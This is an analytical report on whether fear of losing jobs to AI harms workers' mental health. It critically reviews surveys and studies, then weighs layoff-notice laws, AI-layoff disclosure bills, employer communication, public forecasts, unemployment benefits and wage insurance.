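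Other pollsters also have commercial interests. Gallup sells management advice, and ADP sells software for managing staff. Both conclude from their surveys that employers should do more to support and train workers, which may well be true but is also good for their own business. Gallup's prevalence figures are less suspect than its advice, because the company has asked the same question repeatedly and has no obvious reason to prefer 19% to 12%.

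### Early-career mathematicians

Mathematicians may show how people react once AI can do much of what they trained for. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States, taken between 17 September and 8 October 2026. By then AI systems had solved several well-known open problems. 69.9% of respondents said the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the last couple of months.

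The 70% figure would include a young mathematician whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% as well as one who has decided to quit, so it doesn't show how many plan to leave. The question also didn't mention AI, although respondents had just been asked about AI and probably had it in mind.

The sample is a bigger problem. Brandenberger and colleagues asked acquaintances to forward the survey to their departments, and it also spread through group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't respond. If people whose prospects had worsened were twice as likely to respond as others, a true share of 54% would have appeared as 70%. Brandenberger and colleagues say that it is not a rigorous scientific survey. On the other hand, nearly all the answers arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so opinions may have become more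 pessimistic since.

The survey did not measure mental health, but the written answers suggest what people worry about. Several described qualitative job insecurity. One expected to compete by using AI heavily but might prefer to leave, because that kind of mathematics was less enjoyable. Others were afraid to start long projects in case AI solved the problem first, or had stopped sharing unfinished work. One respondent's greatest source of stress was not knowing how universities would judge job candidates in future. Another had become more productive with AI but wrote, "even though I get more things done now, I am much more pessimistic". A few were relaxed, including one who only wanted to know the answers and didn't mind where they came from.

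### The Gallup panel

The best evidence on whether workers feel worse when they fear AI comes from the Gallup panel, because it surveyed some of the same American workers repeatedly between 2023 and early 2026. Makridis compared people's answers when they thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job with the same people's answers when they did not.

| Outcome | Difference when a worker expects to lose the job |
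|---|---|
| Burnout | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
| Engagement at work | 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| Job satisfaction | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Actively looking for another job | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

These differences are small by the usual rule of thumb. If burnout scores follow a bell curve and 16% of unworried workers score above some cut-off, a rise of 0.18 standard deviations would increase that share to about 21%. The differences are also close to the 0.13 standard deviation fall in mental health during a year of job insecurity in Mikucka and colleagues' German data. That suggests that fear of technology is about as unpleasant as other job insecurity, although the studies measured different outcomes.

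None of the four outcomes is a clinical measure. Burnout overlaps with depression, but a person can be exhausted by work without being depressed, and someone who is less engaged may have stopped caring about a job they expect to lose. The Gallup results therefore don't show whether fear of AI raises anyone's risk of depression or an anxiety disorder.

Makridis compares the same workers over time, so stable pessimism can't explain the link between burnout and fear of job loss. The link could still come from a change such as a new, overbearing manager, who could leave someone both burnt out and afraid for their job.

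### More use, more fear

In most of Gallup's survey waves, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as infrequent users to say that technology was very likely to eliminate their job. Makridis suggests this is because frequent users see for themselves how much of their work AI can do. But frequent users also tend to have jobs that are more exposed to AI, so their fear may come from the kind of job they have rather than from how often they use AI.

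*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at a US state transport department during a trial of the AI assistant Copilot. Afterwards, they were less concerned about privacy and the tool's accuracy but more concerned about jobs and skills. In the group with the largest increase, this concern rose by 43 percentage points. The researchers think some of these people were disappointed by the tool and unsure how to fit it into their work, so their concern may be more about skills than dismissal.

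Frequent AI users do better than non-users on some measures. In the ADP survey, 11% of daily AI users felt overloaded, compared with 23% of people who never used AI, and 30% were fully engaged at work, compared with 14%. Bryson and colleagues also found higher engagement among Finns who worked with AI, but no difference in job satisfaction. These averages can hide the effect of fear, as in the studies of robots.

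How employers treat workers seems to matter most for frequent users of AI. Workers who strongly agreed that they were respected at work, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were 6 or 7 percentage points less likely to fear losing their job to technology. Good management made little difference among infrequent users, but among frequent users the link between using AI and fearing it was 6.8 points weaker for those who felt most respected and 11.1 points weaker for those who felt most cared for. The abstract of the underlying working paper, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), however, gives a maximum of 9.0 points.

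These figures may overstate how much managers can reduce workers' fear by being kinder, because workers were not randomly assigned to managers. An employer who plans to replace staff with software may also treat them with less respect, in which case the workers who feel disrespected are right to be afraid. A worker having a good month may also rate both their boss and their future more favourably.

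### Studies that surveyed people only once

Many other studies link fear of AI to worse wellbeing, but most of them surveyed people only once. Wu (2026), in *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, surveyed 530 employees in China and found that those whose work involved more AI were more anxious about it, more anxious employees felt less secure, and less secure employees had lower wellbeing. Wu models anxiety as leading to insecurity and insecurity as leading to lower wellbeing, but a survey done only once can't rule out causation in the opposite direction.

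*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* describes another study, in which Zheng and Zhang linked the belief that AI could take one's job to emotional exhaustion and explained the link partly by work cutting into family time. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI's risks to workers, cites further research linking the perceived threat of displacement to anxiety, depression and less happiness.

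"AI anxiety" also covers more than fear for one's job. The most common questionnaire asks about learning to use AI, humanlike machines and loss of human control as well as job displacement. In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) notes that AI anxiety was particularly high among people over 60 and retirees, most of whom have no job to lose.

### The Japanese study

Yamada and colleagues' study is the main attempt to estimate the effect of fear of AI on psychological distress. They analysed online survey responses from 9,117 employed people who had used AI, collected in the winter of 2025–26. They excluded people who had never used AI, about half of all respondents, because they weren't asked the detailed questions about it. Respondents rated the statement "I am anxious that my job might be replaced by AI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Nearly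 half chose 1, and only 1.5% chose 7. More people (26%) agreed at least somewhat that they were anxious about failing to keep up with AI.

About 14% of the workers scored as severely distressed on the K6, a six-question measure of psychological distress. Yamada and colleagues used occupational exposure to AI as an instrumental variable for worry, and estimated that worry greatly reduces engagement at work and the sense that one's work is meaningful, and makes people want to quit.

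The effect on distress was statistically significant among workers aged 35 or under and among self-employed people, but not in the full sample. The table compares people who strongly agreed that they were anxious with those who strongly disagreed. The units are roughly standard deviations of underlying distress, and the 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | People | Effect on distress | 95% confidence interval |
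|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,117 | +0.7 | −4.2 to +5.6 |
| Aged 35 or under | 4,234 | +2.6 | +1.5 to +3.8 |
| Aged 36 to 55 | 3,521 | +1.5 | −2.1 to +5.1 |
| Aged 56 or over | 1,362 | −1.3 | −4.3 to +1.8 |
| Regular employees | 6,554 | +1.5 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Non-regular employees | 1,976 | −1.2 | −6.3 to +3.8 |
| Self-employed | 587 | +2.7 | +0.2 to +5.3 |

The overall result is almost uninformative because its interval, from −4.2 to +5.6 standard deviations, includes both zero and effects far larger than any study of unemployment has found.

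Yamada and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that worry about AI harms the mental health only of the young and the self-employed. The interval for workers aged 36 to 55 contains the whole interval for the younger group, so the effect on them could be just as large. Younger workers may well be more vulnerable, as they were to general job insecurity in Sweden, but this study can't establish that.

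The self-employed group is very small, and only about nine of its members strongly agreed if they did so at the same rate as everyone else. Exposure also predicted worry only weakly in this group, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how the answers are distributed. In a separate analysis, the same model implies that worry makes self-employed people much more engaged in their work but employees much less engaged. Yamada and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to withdraw from their own business when it is under threat, but an unstable model seems at least as likely an explanation.

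Even the clearest result, an effect of 2.6 standard deviations on young workers, seems implausibly large. It is nearly twenty times the 0.14 implied by Kim and von dem Knesebeck's meta-analysis of job insecurity. Comparing the most and least worried people should give a larger effect than comparing people with insecure and secure jobs, but not that much larger.

### Does exposure affect distress only through worry?

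These estimates are valid only if exposure to AI affects people's mood solely by making them worry about being replaced. Yamada and colleagues argue that this assumption holds because their exposure index measures what AI could do in a job, not what an employer has used it for. They also adjusted for education, income, employment type and other differences. But about two-thirds of their sample used AI at work, so AI may already have changed the tasks of people in highly exposed jobs.

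The size of the estimates suggests that the assumption is wrong. In a simpler version of the analysis, each step up the seven-point worry scale lowers engagement by 2.1 points on a scale from 3 to 12. Moving from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" is six steps, so it would lower engagement by almost 13 points, but engagement can fall by at most 9.

A comparison of two kinds of job shows how this can happen. In manufacturing, clerical jobs score 0.61 on the exposure index and professional jobs 0.35. The published estimates imply that clerical workers are about 0.2 steps more worried about AI than similar professionals, and 0.43 points less engaged. The method attributes the whole difference in engagement to the difference in worry, which gives a drop of about 2.1 points for each step of worry (0.43 divided by about 0.2). But clerical work may have been less engaging than professional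 work since long before ChatGPT.

The same problem affects the K6. Exposure changes worry so little that a small difference in distress between occupations produces a large apparent effect. If, for reasons unrelated to AI, clerical workers score only 0.1 points higher than professionals on the 24-point scale, the method adds 0.5 points to the estimated effect of each one-step increase in worry.

Yamada and colleagues tried a second index, which covers automation by robots as well as AI. The two indices differ on which jobs are at risk.

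| Manufacturing jobs | Exposure to generative AI | Automation risk (AI and robots) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Clerical | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Production | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Cleaning, packing and similar | 0.16 | 0.49 |

If worry were the only route from exposure to distress, both indices should give broadly similar estimates of worry's effect, unless worry affects clerical workers and cleaners very differently. With the first index, each step up in worry raises the K6 by an estimated 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.4 to 2.0). With the second, the estimate is a statistically significant 5.8 points (1.9 to 9.8). The higher estimate can't hold across the whole worry scale, because five steps would add 29 points to the K6, which has a maximum of 24.

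Yamada and colleagues present the second result as confirmation of their findings, but it more likely reflects the second index giving its highest scores to cleaners and packers. If these workers score about 1.2 points worse than professionals on the K6, perhaps because of money problems or physical strain that the adjustments don't fully capture, the method would produce the 5.8 even if worry about AI had no effect.

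The study therefore does not show whether fear of AI causes distress in Japan. Surveying the same people over time, as Gallup does, but adding the K6 distress scale, would be more informative than using a better instrument.

### "AI replacement dysfunction"

In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, published in the medical journal Cureus, McNamara and Thornton (2025) of the University of Florida propose a name for severe distress about being replaced by AI. They describe an intense and persistent fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete, often with significant difficulty in functioning. Symptoms can include anxiety, insomnia, hopelessness, paranoia and a loss of professional identity. The proposal covers people who have already lost their jobs as well as those who only fear losing them.

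McNamara and Thornton did not interview patients, report cases or survey workers for their article, so their description of the condition is a prediction. They state that the condition is not a formal diagnosis in the DSM, the manual American psychiatrists use. Press coverage has been less careful. The headline of the University of Florida's *UF researchers identify mental health effects of AI-driven job insecurity* (2026) implies that they had found such effects, and Landymore writes of "devastating psychological impacts".

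McNamara and Thornton also offer a questionnaire with five statements, each scored from 0 to 4:

- The person worries that AI will replace their job or profession.
- They feel that new technology is making their skills obsolete.
- They avoid news or conversations about AI or automation.
- They have trouble imagining a meaningful future in their career.
- They feel distressed when they think about AI changing their workplace.

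A total of 10 or more may justify further questions, although McNamara and Thornton say researchers still need to test the questionnaire and set a proper cut-off. A calm, realistic payroll administrator could reach 10 by scoring 4 for obsolete skills, 3 for worry and 3 for a doubtful future in payroll, even while sleeping well, enjoying their evenings and training as a nurse. The questionnaire doesn't cover sleep, daily functioning or how long the feelings have lasted, although difficulty in functioning is central to the proposed condition.

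A label could be useful. A patient who complains of insomnia may not mention AI unless the doctor asks, and McNamara and Thornton's opening questions about recent changes at work could prompt them to. A label might also make people less ashamed to seek help and encourage researchers to count cases. Patients could benefit straight away, because the treatments McNamara and Thornton recommend already exist, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia and help in building an identity outside work.

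Jo argues that AI anxiety is better understood as a stressor that can trigger or worsen symptoms than as a separate disorder, because evidence that it causes psychiatric illness is still limited. One of the few relevant studies Jo cites surveyed 217 Romanian adults once and found that stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The survey measured technology-related stress in general, not fear of losing a job.

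Psychiatrists can already diagnose adjustment disorder in people who react to an identifiable stress with marked distress or difficulty functioning, whether the stress is a divorce, a factory closure or new software at work. If the symptoms are severe enough, the person may have major depression, and the usual treatments apply whatever the cause. In their definition, McNamara and Thornton expect the symptoms to arise in the absence of other primary psychiatric disorders, so a worker whose fear of AI led to major depression might not qualify, even though they would be the most seriously affected.

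A diagnosis could also suggest that the problem lies in the patient when the job is partly the cause. McNamara and Thornton try to avoid this by calling such fears legitimate and urging doctors to press for policy changes. Still, an employer might find it easier to offer counselling for a "dysfunction" than to disclose which jobs it plans to cut.

A separate diagnosis would be justified if people who fear AI had different symptoms from people who fear an ordinary layoff, recovered at a different rate, or needed different treatment. Roll and colleagues found that fear for a whole occupation is related to burnout even after accounting for ordinary job insecurity. This suggests that the worry may be distinct, but it isn't evidence of a distinct illness. Researchers could test for one by giving people with each kind of fear the same clinical interview and following them for a year or two.

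## Warning workers: notice, communication and public forecasts

Doctors can treat workers whose fear of AI makes them ill, but employers and governments have more control over what those workers know about the future of their jobs. If the payroll administrator's employer had secretly decided to replace the payroll team with software in eighteen months, telling the team now would give the administrator eighteen months to find other work, but also to worry about losing the job. In Miele's British data, expecting a redundancy was linked to far more distress than people avoided by changing jobs in time, although those who did so also kept most of their income.

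Most of Miele's workers, however, were relying on rumours. A formal notice tells workers when their jobs will end and usually comes with pay until then, so it may help them more than a rumour that causes as much worry.

### What notice laws require

Every OECD country requires employers to warn workers before a layoff, according to *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024). The United States has one of the least generous rules, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. The table compares the Swedish rules with the Act as described in a California Legislature bill analysis.

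| | United States (federal) | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Within 30 days, a plant closing that affects 50 or more employees, a layoff of 50 to 499 full-time staff who make up at least a third of those at the site, or any layoff of 500 or more | A layoff of even one worker |
| Length | 60 days | 1 month for people with less than 2 years' service, rising to 6 months after 10 years |
| Coverage | Employers with 100 or more full-time employees | Individual employees, however small the layoff |

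Many Swedish agreements between unions and employers add another six months of notice for white-collar workers over 55 with ten years' service. A Swedish firm that plans to lay off five or more people at one plant within three months must also tell the public employment service.

If an American company with 900 staff at one site lays off its 12 payroll administrators, federal law requires no notice. Some states are stricter. New York requires 90 days' notice, and a layoff of 25 full-time employees can trigger it if they make up a third of the site's workforce (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). In Sweden, a payroll administrator with eleven years' service would get six months' notice.

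None of these rules covers a job that disappears because nobody fills it. Suppose a company has 60 payroll administrators, a fifth of them leave each year, and the company stops replacing them because software can do more of the work. After three years about 31 remain. The company has cut the team by almost half without laying anyone off, so it never had to give notice, even in Sweden. The remaining administrators can see the empty desks and can guess what that means for their own jobs. The American and French studies of young workers suggest that AI has so far affected employment mainly through hiring, which these laws don't cover.

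California considered closing this gap. A June 2026 version of the bill SB 951, described in another California Legislature analysis, would have required employers to notify the state when AI ended hiring for a job and to explain why they were using the AI. Lawmakers dropped that requirement, and the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), only orders a state agency to report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The report may recommend requiring notice of hiring halts, but the agency can also comply by summarising existing research.

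### What longer notice does for workers

Cederlöf and colleagues used the Swedish rule for over-55s to estimate the effects of longer notice. They compared white-collar workers who were just over 55 when they received notice with those who were just under. The two groups should be alike in most ways, except that many of the older workers qualify for longer notice.

Workers just under the threshold typically got 6.7 months' notice, and those just over it got about 2.6 months more. The workers with more notice stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer, and their time out of work fell by almost as much. Each extra month of notice also raised the wage in their next job by about 1.7%, mainly for people who changed jobs without becoming unemployed in between.

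Some employers gave older workers extra severance pay instead of the full notice. Cederlöf and colleagues separated the effects of severance and notice, and found that larger severance payments kept people out of work longer and did not raise their later wages. Notice seems to help because people search for jobs more effectively while they are still employed. The researchers estimated that the same search effort yields 12% to 25% more for employed people than for unemployed people.

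Longer notice costs employers money, since workers' productivity fell by roughly a third after they received notice. The economists estimated that the gains still exceeded the losses by about 30% of a month's income per worker.

The effect of longer notice on mental health is less clear, and Cederlöf and colleagues did not examine it. In effect, the older workers spent about a month longer in a job that was ending and a month less out of work. In Mikucka and colleagues' German data, a year of insecurity lowered mental health less than half as much as a year of unemployment, so longer notice should help. But Green found that Australians who were certain of losing their jobs felt about as bad as unemployed people. If that applies to people under notice, longer notice would improve their finances and their next job more than their mood.

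The Swedish study also provides little evidence on the value of knowing earlier. Workers in the same layoff usually learn about it at about the same time, so longer notice for the over-55s mostly meant a later last day and more months of pay. A manager who warns the payroll team a year early, without promising to keep anyone on for longer, gives them earlier information but no extra pay.

Even workers who receive a formal notice sometimes keep their jobs. In the Swedish study, 11% of the workers aged 52 to 58 were still with the same employer two years after receiving notice.

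### Making employers report AI job cuts

Several American governments now want employers to disclose when they lay off workers because of AI. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes the rules in California, New York and Connecticut and the bills before Congress. New York's legislature has also passed a broader reporting bill (*New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, National Law Review, 2026). The table shows the status of each measure in early December 2026.

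| Measure | What employers must disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff form | Whether automation contributed to the layoffs | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs that require notice are connected to AI | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Which jobs and tasks AI is replacing, in layoff notices | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs cut, added and left unfilled because of AI | Passed June 2026; sponsors were urging the governor to sign in August |
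| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports on AI-related layoffs | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and the House in June 2026 |

Giella says SB 951 takes effect in July 2027, but the act's text gives no effective date, and new California laws normally take effect on 1 January. The act changes what a notice must contain. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the 60-day notice period, the thresholds and the penalties stay the same.

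New York's experience suggests that employers will volunteer little about automation. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed layoff notices in roughly the first year of the new form, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. Yet employers across the country cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to figures Giella quotes from the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas. The two counts cover different periods and places, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But companies may be more willing to tell investors that AI is making them efficient than to tell a regulator that it is replacing their staff. Some of the 142,393 cuts may also have had little to do with AI.

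The New York bill, *Senate Bill S8706B* (New York State Senate, 2026), is the only one of these measures that clearly covers the 60-person payroll team that shrinks by attrition. It would require any company with more than 50 employees, and any publicly traded company, to estimate how many previously filled posts it has decided not to fill because of AI. The state would then publish totals by sector, region and company size. An administrator could learn from these totals whether other employers in the state are cutting office jobs, but not what their own employer is planning. Accurate statistics might calm some workers and alarm others, depending on the numbers.

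### Telling staff what will happen

Employers can tell their staff far more than any law requires. The best-known test of whether this helps is a field experiment by Schweiger and DeNisi (1991), *Communication with Employees Following a Merger*. An organisation had just announced a merger, which often puts jobs at risk. Employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", a programme of frank communication, while those at another received limited information.

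Schweiger and DeNisi collected data four times. The preview reduced what they called the dysfunctional outcomes of the merger, and the benefit lasted until the end of the study. On some measures, employees returned to about where they had been before the announcement. The preview was realistic, not just reassuring, so the result fits the idea from appraisal theory that people cope better when they know what they are facing.

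However, the experiment had only one plant in each group, and surveying more people at each plant wouldn't fix that. Even if the preview had no effect, the plant that received it would have done better about half the time, for instance because the other plant lost a popular manager that month. Knowing how employees felt before the announcement helps rule out existing differences, but not later events that affected only one plant.

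In *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004) surveyed 140 pilots during an airline takeover and followed 104 of them through to a third survey. Communication helped reduce the pilots' uncertainty and predicted how they felt. But the researchers did not control how much information each pilot received, so the calmer pilots may simply have paid more attention to what the company told them.

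Angwin, Mellahi and colleagues (2014) report that most researchers who study mergers think more communication is better, but argue that different types may affect employees' commitment quite differently. The type also matters with AI, because employers may know less about which jobs will go. The managers of a merger can often say which sites will close, but an employer testing payroll software may not know how many administrators it will need in two years. A manager who promises that everyone's job is safe may have to break the promise. The manager could still say what the software will do first, who will decide about the team, and when. If administrators knew the date of the decision, they would at least know that they needn't study every rumour until then.

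Workers might also worry less if they had a say in how their employer uses the technology. Selenko and colleagues expect this to matter, and Gallup's finding that frequent AI users are less afraid when they feel respected is consistent with it, but there is little direct evidence. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) surveyed workers and found them eager to learn about new technologies but concerned about the consequences. They expected automation to help them develop new skills and were neutral about its effect on their job security. This suggests that many workers would want to take part in decisions about new technology, but it doesn't show that taking part would reduce their distress. An employer with twenty offices could test this by letting staff in ten of them, chosen at random, help plan the new system, and measuring distress in all twenty before and after.

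### Forecasts from AI executives

Most workers first hear about AI's threat to their jobs from someone other than their employer. In a 2025 television interview, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the federal reporting bill, said that "experts project" the same unemployment figures. Executives in other industries are also making forecasts. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts the job cuts, told Giella that consumer goods makers and insurers are tying AI to their long-term plans for how work gets done.

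The workers these forecasts describe are also more worried. In *What is Work For?*, 40% of white-collar workers were concerned that AI would replace their job, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. The forecasts may have contributed to this, but white-collar workers can also see for themselves how AI handles office tasks such as spreadsheets.

A forecast about jobs in general doesn't necessarily make people fear for their own. Workers surveyed for *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* thought on balance that the particular technologies they were asked about would displace jobs, but they were neutral about automation's effect on job displacement in their own communities. The questions differed in sampling and wording, so the comparison is rough.

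Experiments on information about automation have mostly measured people's plans. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave employers such information and asked what they would do. The share planning to train their staff to work with automation rose by about 5 percentage points, from 76%, while plans for general training, such as part-time study, didn't change significantly. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which information about automation risks made employees more willing to take part in training. But some people who say they are willing may never enrol. To weigh a forecast's benefits against its harm, researchers would also have to measure distress, and check months later how participants had slept and whether they had taken a course.

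The case against public forecasts is that many of the people who hear them can't do much in response. A 52-year-old payroll administrator who hears Amodei's forecast doesn't learn whether their job is at risk, whether they have one year or five, or which occupation would be safer. They may have a mortgage and no money for a degree. According to the theories of Lazarus and Hobfoll, such a threat should be especially hard on someone with few ways to respond and few resources to spare.

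In Mikucka and colleagues' data, mental health scores were 1.9 points lower in a year of insecurity and 4.6 points lower in a year of unemployment. As a rough estimate, a forecast would therefore have to save a worried person about five months of unemployment for each year of worry it causes to offset the harm. If only one in five of the worried people would ever have lost their job, each of those would have to avoid about two years of unemployment for each year of worry. This estimate counts only mental health, leaves out lasting effects, and assumes that worry about a forecast is as harmful as other insecurity, which may well be too pessimistic. But if people worry about a vague warning for five years, the job searches it prompts are unlikely to prevent enough unemployment to offset the harm.

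The strongest reasons to make forecasts public concern other people. A 17-year-old can still choose what to study, an employer can start training staff, and a legislature can prepare before layoffs begin, but none of them can act on a forecast that AI executives keep to themselves. Hawley could use the unemployment forecast to argue for better data because it was public. Silence might not spare the administrator much worry, because they may already use the software at work. Staff at the Property Services Agency had mostly rumours to go on, and found that stressful.

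It would be hard to warn students and legislators without also frightening the administrator, so improving the forecasts seems better than suppressing them. Amodei's forecast covers every entry-level white-collar job, and its longest timeline is five times its shortest. A forecaster could instead name the occupations and tasks, give a probability for each year, and say what evidence would change the forecast. AI executives know more than most people about what their next systems will do, but they also have a commercial interest in making those systems sound powerful.

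Public forecasters don't know what a particular employer will do with its payroll team. The employer knows more but has less reason to speak. In Cederlöf and colleagues' model, firms that foresee a layoff never warn their workers unless the law makes them, because a warning lowers the firm's productivity, while the benefit of an earlier job search goes to the worker. An AI executive who predicts the end of entry-level office work doesn't bear that loss. Workers therefore tend to hear early from forecasters who can't tell them about their own jobs, and only later from their employers.

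### What makes a warning useful

A useful warning would come from someone the administrator has reason to believe, specify which jobs are going and when, and offer a next step. For example, their employer might write that software will take over timesheets on 30 June next year and that eight of the twelve payroll posts will end that day. The letter might add that managers will decide by the end of March who stays, and that the company will pay for a bookkeeping course starting in January.

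The evidence is strongest for the date. The Swedish study shows that workers do better, at least in pay and time out of work, when their employer has to keep paying them until a later date. Schweiger and DeNisi tested specific and honest information only as part of a whole programme at one plant, so nobody can tell which part helped. The experiments on automation risk suggest that people are more willing to train after a warning, but they don't show whether having a place on a course makes the warning easier to bear. Credibility may be the least studied. If executives predict mass layoffs every year and the layoffs don't come, workers may stop listening, including those whose employer is about to make layoffs.

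California's new notices come close to the letter in the example. Employers must state how many jobs AI is replacing, in which occupations and locations, and which tasks it will take over. They must also give contact details for a local board that helps people find work or training. But the administrator will get a notice only if their site has at least 75 staff and their employer lays off 50 or more of them within 30 days, closes the site, or moves it at least 100 miles away.

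## Income support, retraining and guaranteed jobs

A warning gives a payroll administrator time to prepare, but it doesn't help them pay the mortgage if they can't find another job. Governments can make job loss less likely or less costly, and either might ease the fears of people who are still employed. However, most research on these policies measures how people fare after losing a job, not how much they worried beforehand.

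### What each policy could change

A simple formula covers the financial side of the threat:

Expected loss = chance of losing the job × (months out of work × monthly pay × share of pay that benefits don't replace + later loss of earnings)

Suppose the administrator earns €3,000 a month and thinks they have a 20% chance of losing their job. If they lose it, they expect to spend eight months out of work on benefits that replace half their pay, losing €12,000, and then to earn €500 a month less than before for two years, losing another €12,000. Their expected loss is 20% of €24,000, or €4,800. The table shows how different policies would change that figure and what other harm they might reduce.

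| Policy | Change in the example | Expected loss | Other harm it might reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | €4,800 | – |
| Higher unemployment benefits | Replace 80% of pay | €3,360 | Little |
| Wage insurance | Covers half of the later loss of earnings | €3,600 | Little |
| Short-time work or employment protection | Halves the chance of losing the job | €2,400 | Loss of the latent functions |
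| Retraining or help with job search | Halves the time out of work | €3,600 | Powerlessness |
| Job guarantee | Offers a job after nine months | €4,800 | Loss of the latent functions in long unemployment |
| Basic income | Pays everyone €600 a month | €4,800 | Powerlessness |

The job guarantee doesn't change the figure, because the administrator expects to find work within eight months, but it would protect them if they were wrong. The basic income doesn't change the figure either, because they would receive the €600 with or without a job. They would still have more to live on if they lost their job.

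Worry doesn't follow the formula exactly, and the formula leaves out the latent functions of employment, such as routine and status.

### Do unemployment benefits reassure people in work?

Generous benefits might comfort many people who never claim them. Carr and Chung (2014), in *Employment insecurity and life satisfaction*, tested this with a 2010 survey of workers in 22 European countries. They counted as insecure any worker who said it was "not at all true" that their job was secure and who also thought it would be very difficult to find a similar one. About 8% of workers met both conditions. On a scale from 0 to 10, their life satisfaction averaged 0.2 points lower than that of otherwise similar workers.

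The gap was much larger in Spain, Portugal and Greece, where unemployed people got little support. In Denmark, Austria and Belgium, where support was generous, there was no gap. Four of the six measures of generosity that Carr and Chung tested made a significant difference: total spending on labour market policies, spending on active policies such as training, spending on passive support such as benefits, and the share of earlier pay that benefits replace for the long-term unemployed.

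The three spending measures are hard to interpret, because Carr and Chung divided each country's spending by its unemployment rate. If two countries each spend 2% of national income, one with 5% unemployment scores four times as high as one with 20%, which was Spain's rate in 2010. Insecure workers in Spain may have been unhappier because jobs were scarce, whatever the government spent. The share of pay that benefits replace doesn't have this problem, but it could reflect other features of a generous welfare state. Carr and Chung describe their findings as preliminary.

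Spending on job programmes seemed to matter most for manual workers, temporary workers and people in manufacturing. The replacement rate mattered more for full-time workers and people over 30, perhaps because younger and part-time workers often haven't paid in for long enough to qualify for benefits. A 38-year-old payroll administrator with a permanent contract might therefore find higher benefits more reassuring than more spending on these programmes.

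A larger study, *The Effects of Unemployment and Insecure Jobs on Well-Being* by Voßemer and colleagues, found no such buffer. It analysed surveys of 89,242 people in 26 European countries from 2002 to 2012. The table shows how much less satisfied people were than workers with permanent contracts, and how the gap changed where policy was one standard deviation more generous. A positive change means a smaller gap.

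| Group | Gap in life satisfaction | Change with higher benefits | Change with more active spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | −0.97 | +0.16 | −0.17 |
| In an insecure job | −0.22 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Higher benefits went with less unhappiness among unemployed people but made almost no difference to people in insecure jobs. The margin of error is small enough to rule out a reduction of much more than a third in the insecure workers' gap. (Active spending went with a larger gap for unemployed people, possibly because participants in job schemes count as employed, which leaves the worst-off in the unemployed group.)

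Voßemer and colleagues defined an insecure job as one with a temporary contract or no contract. They did not ask whether people feared losing their jobs, so their result is weak evidence about permanent employees who fear AI. Temporary workers are also less likely to qualify for generous benefits. Carr and Chung's study is more relevant, but it covers a single year in the middle of a financial crisis. It remains unclear whether higher benefits make worried employees feel better.

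Benefits may still prevent some suicides. Regmi reports that US counties had fewer suicides after mass layoffs when their state's unemployment insurance was more generous, although drug overdose deaths did not change. County figures include people who kept their jobs, but they don't show whether any of the suicides prevented were in that group.

Benefits can only reassure people who expect to receive them. US unemployment insurance excludes millions of workers, including many entry-level, part-time, self-employed and gig workers, according to the research organisation Equitable Growth. This gap is serious if AI mainly affects people at the start of their careers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment, which suggests that many people who lose their jobs are not receiving benefits.

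### Insuring wages

An experienced payroll administrator may worry more about starting again on a beginner's salary than about finding any job at all. Wage insurance covers part of the drop in pay. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers aged 50 or older could receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $42,000 could get $4,000 a year.

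Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with people slightly too young. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. NBER's summary of the research, also titled *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, notes that the insurance might lead people to rush into unsuitable jobs and stay on low pay once the payments stop. The higher total earnings suggest that this was not a serious problem on average.

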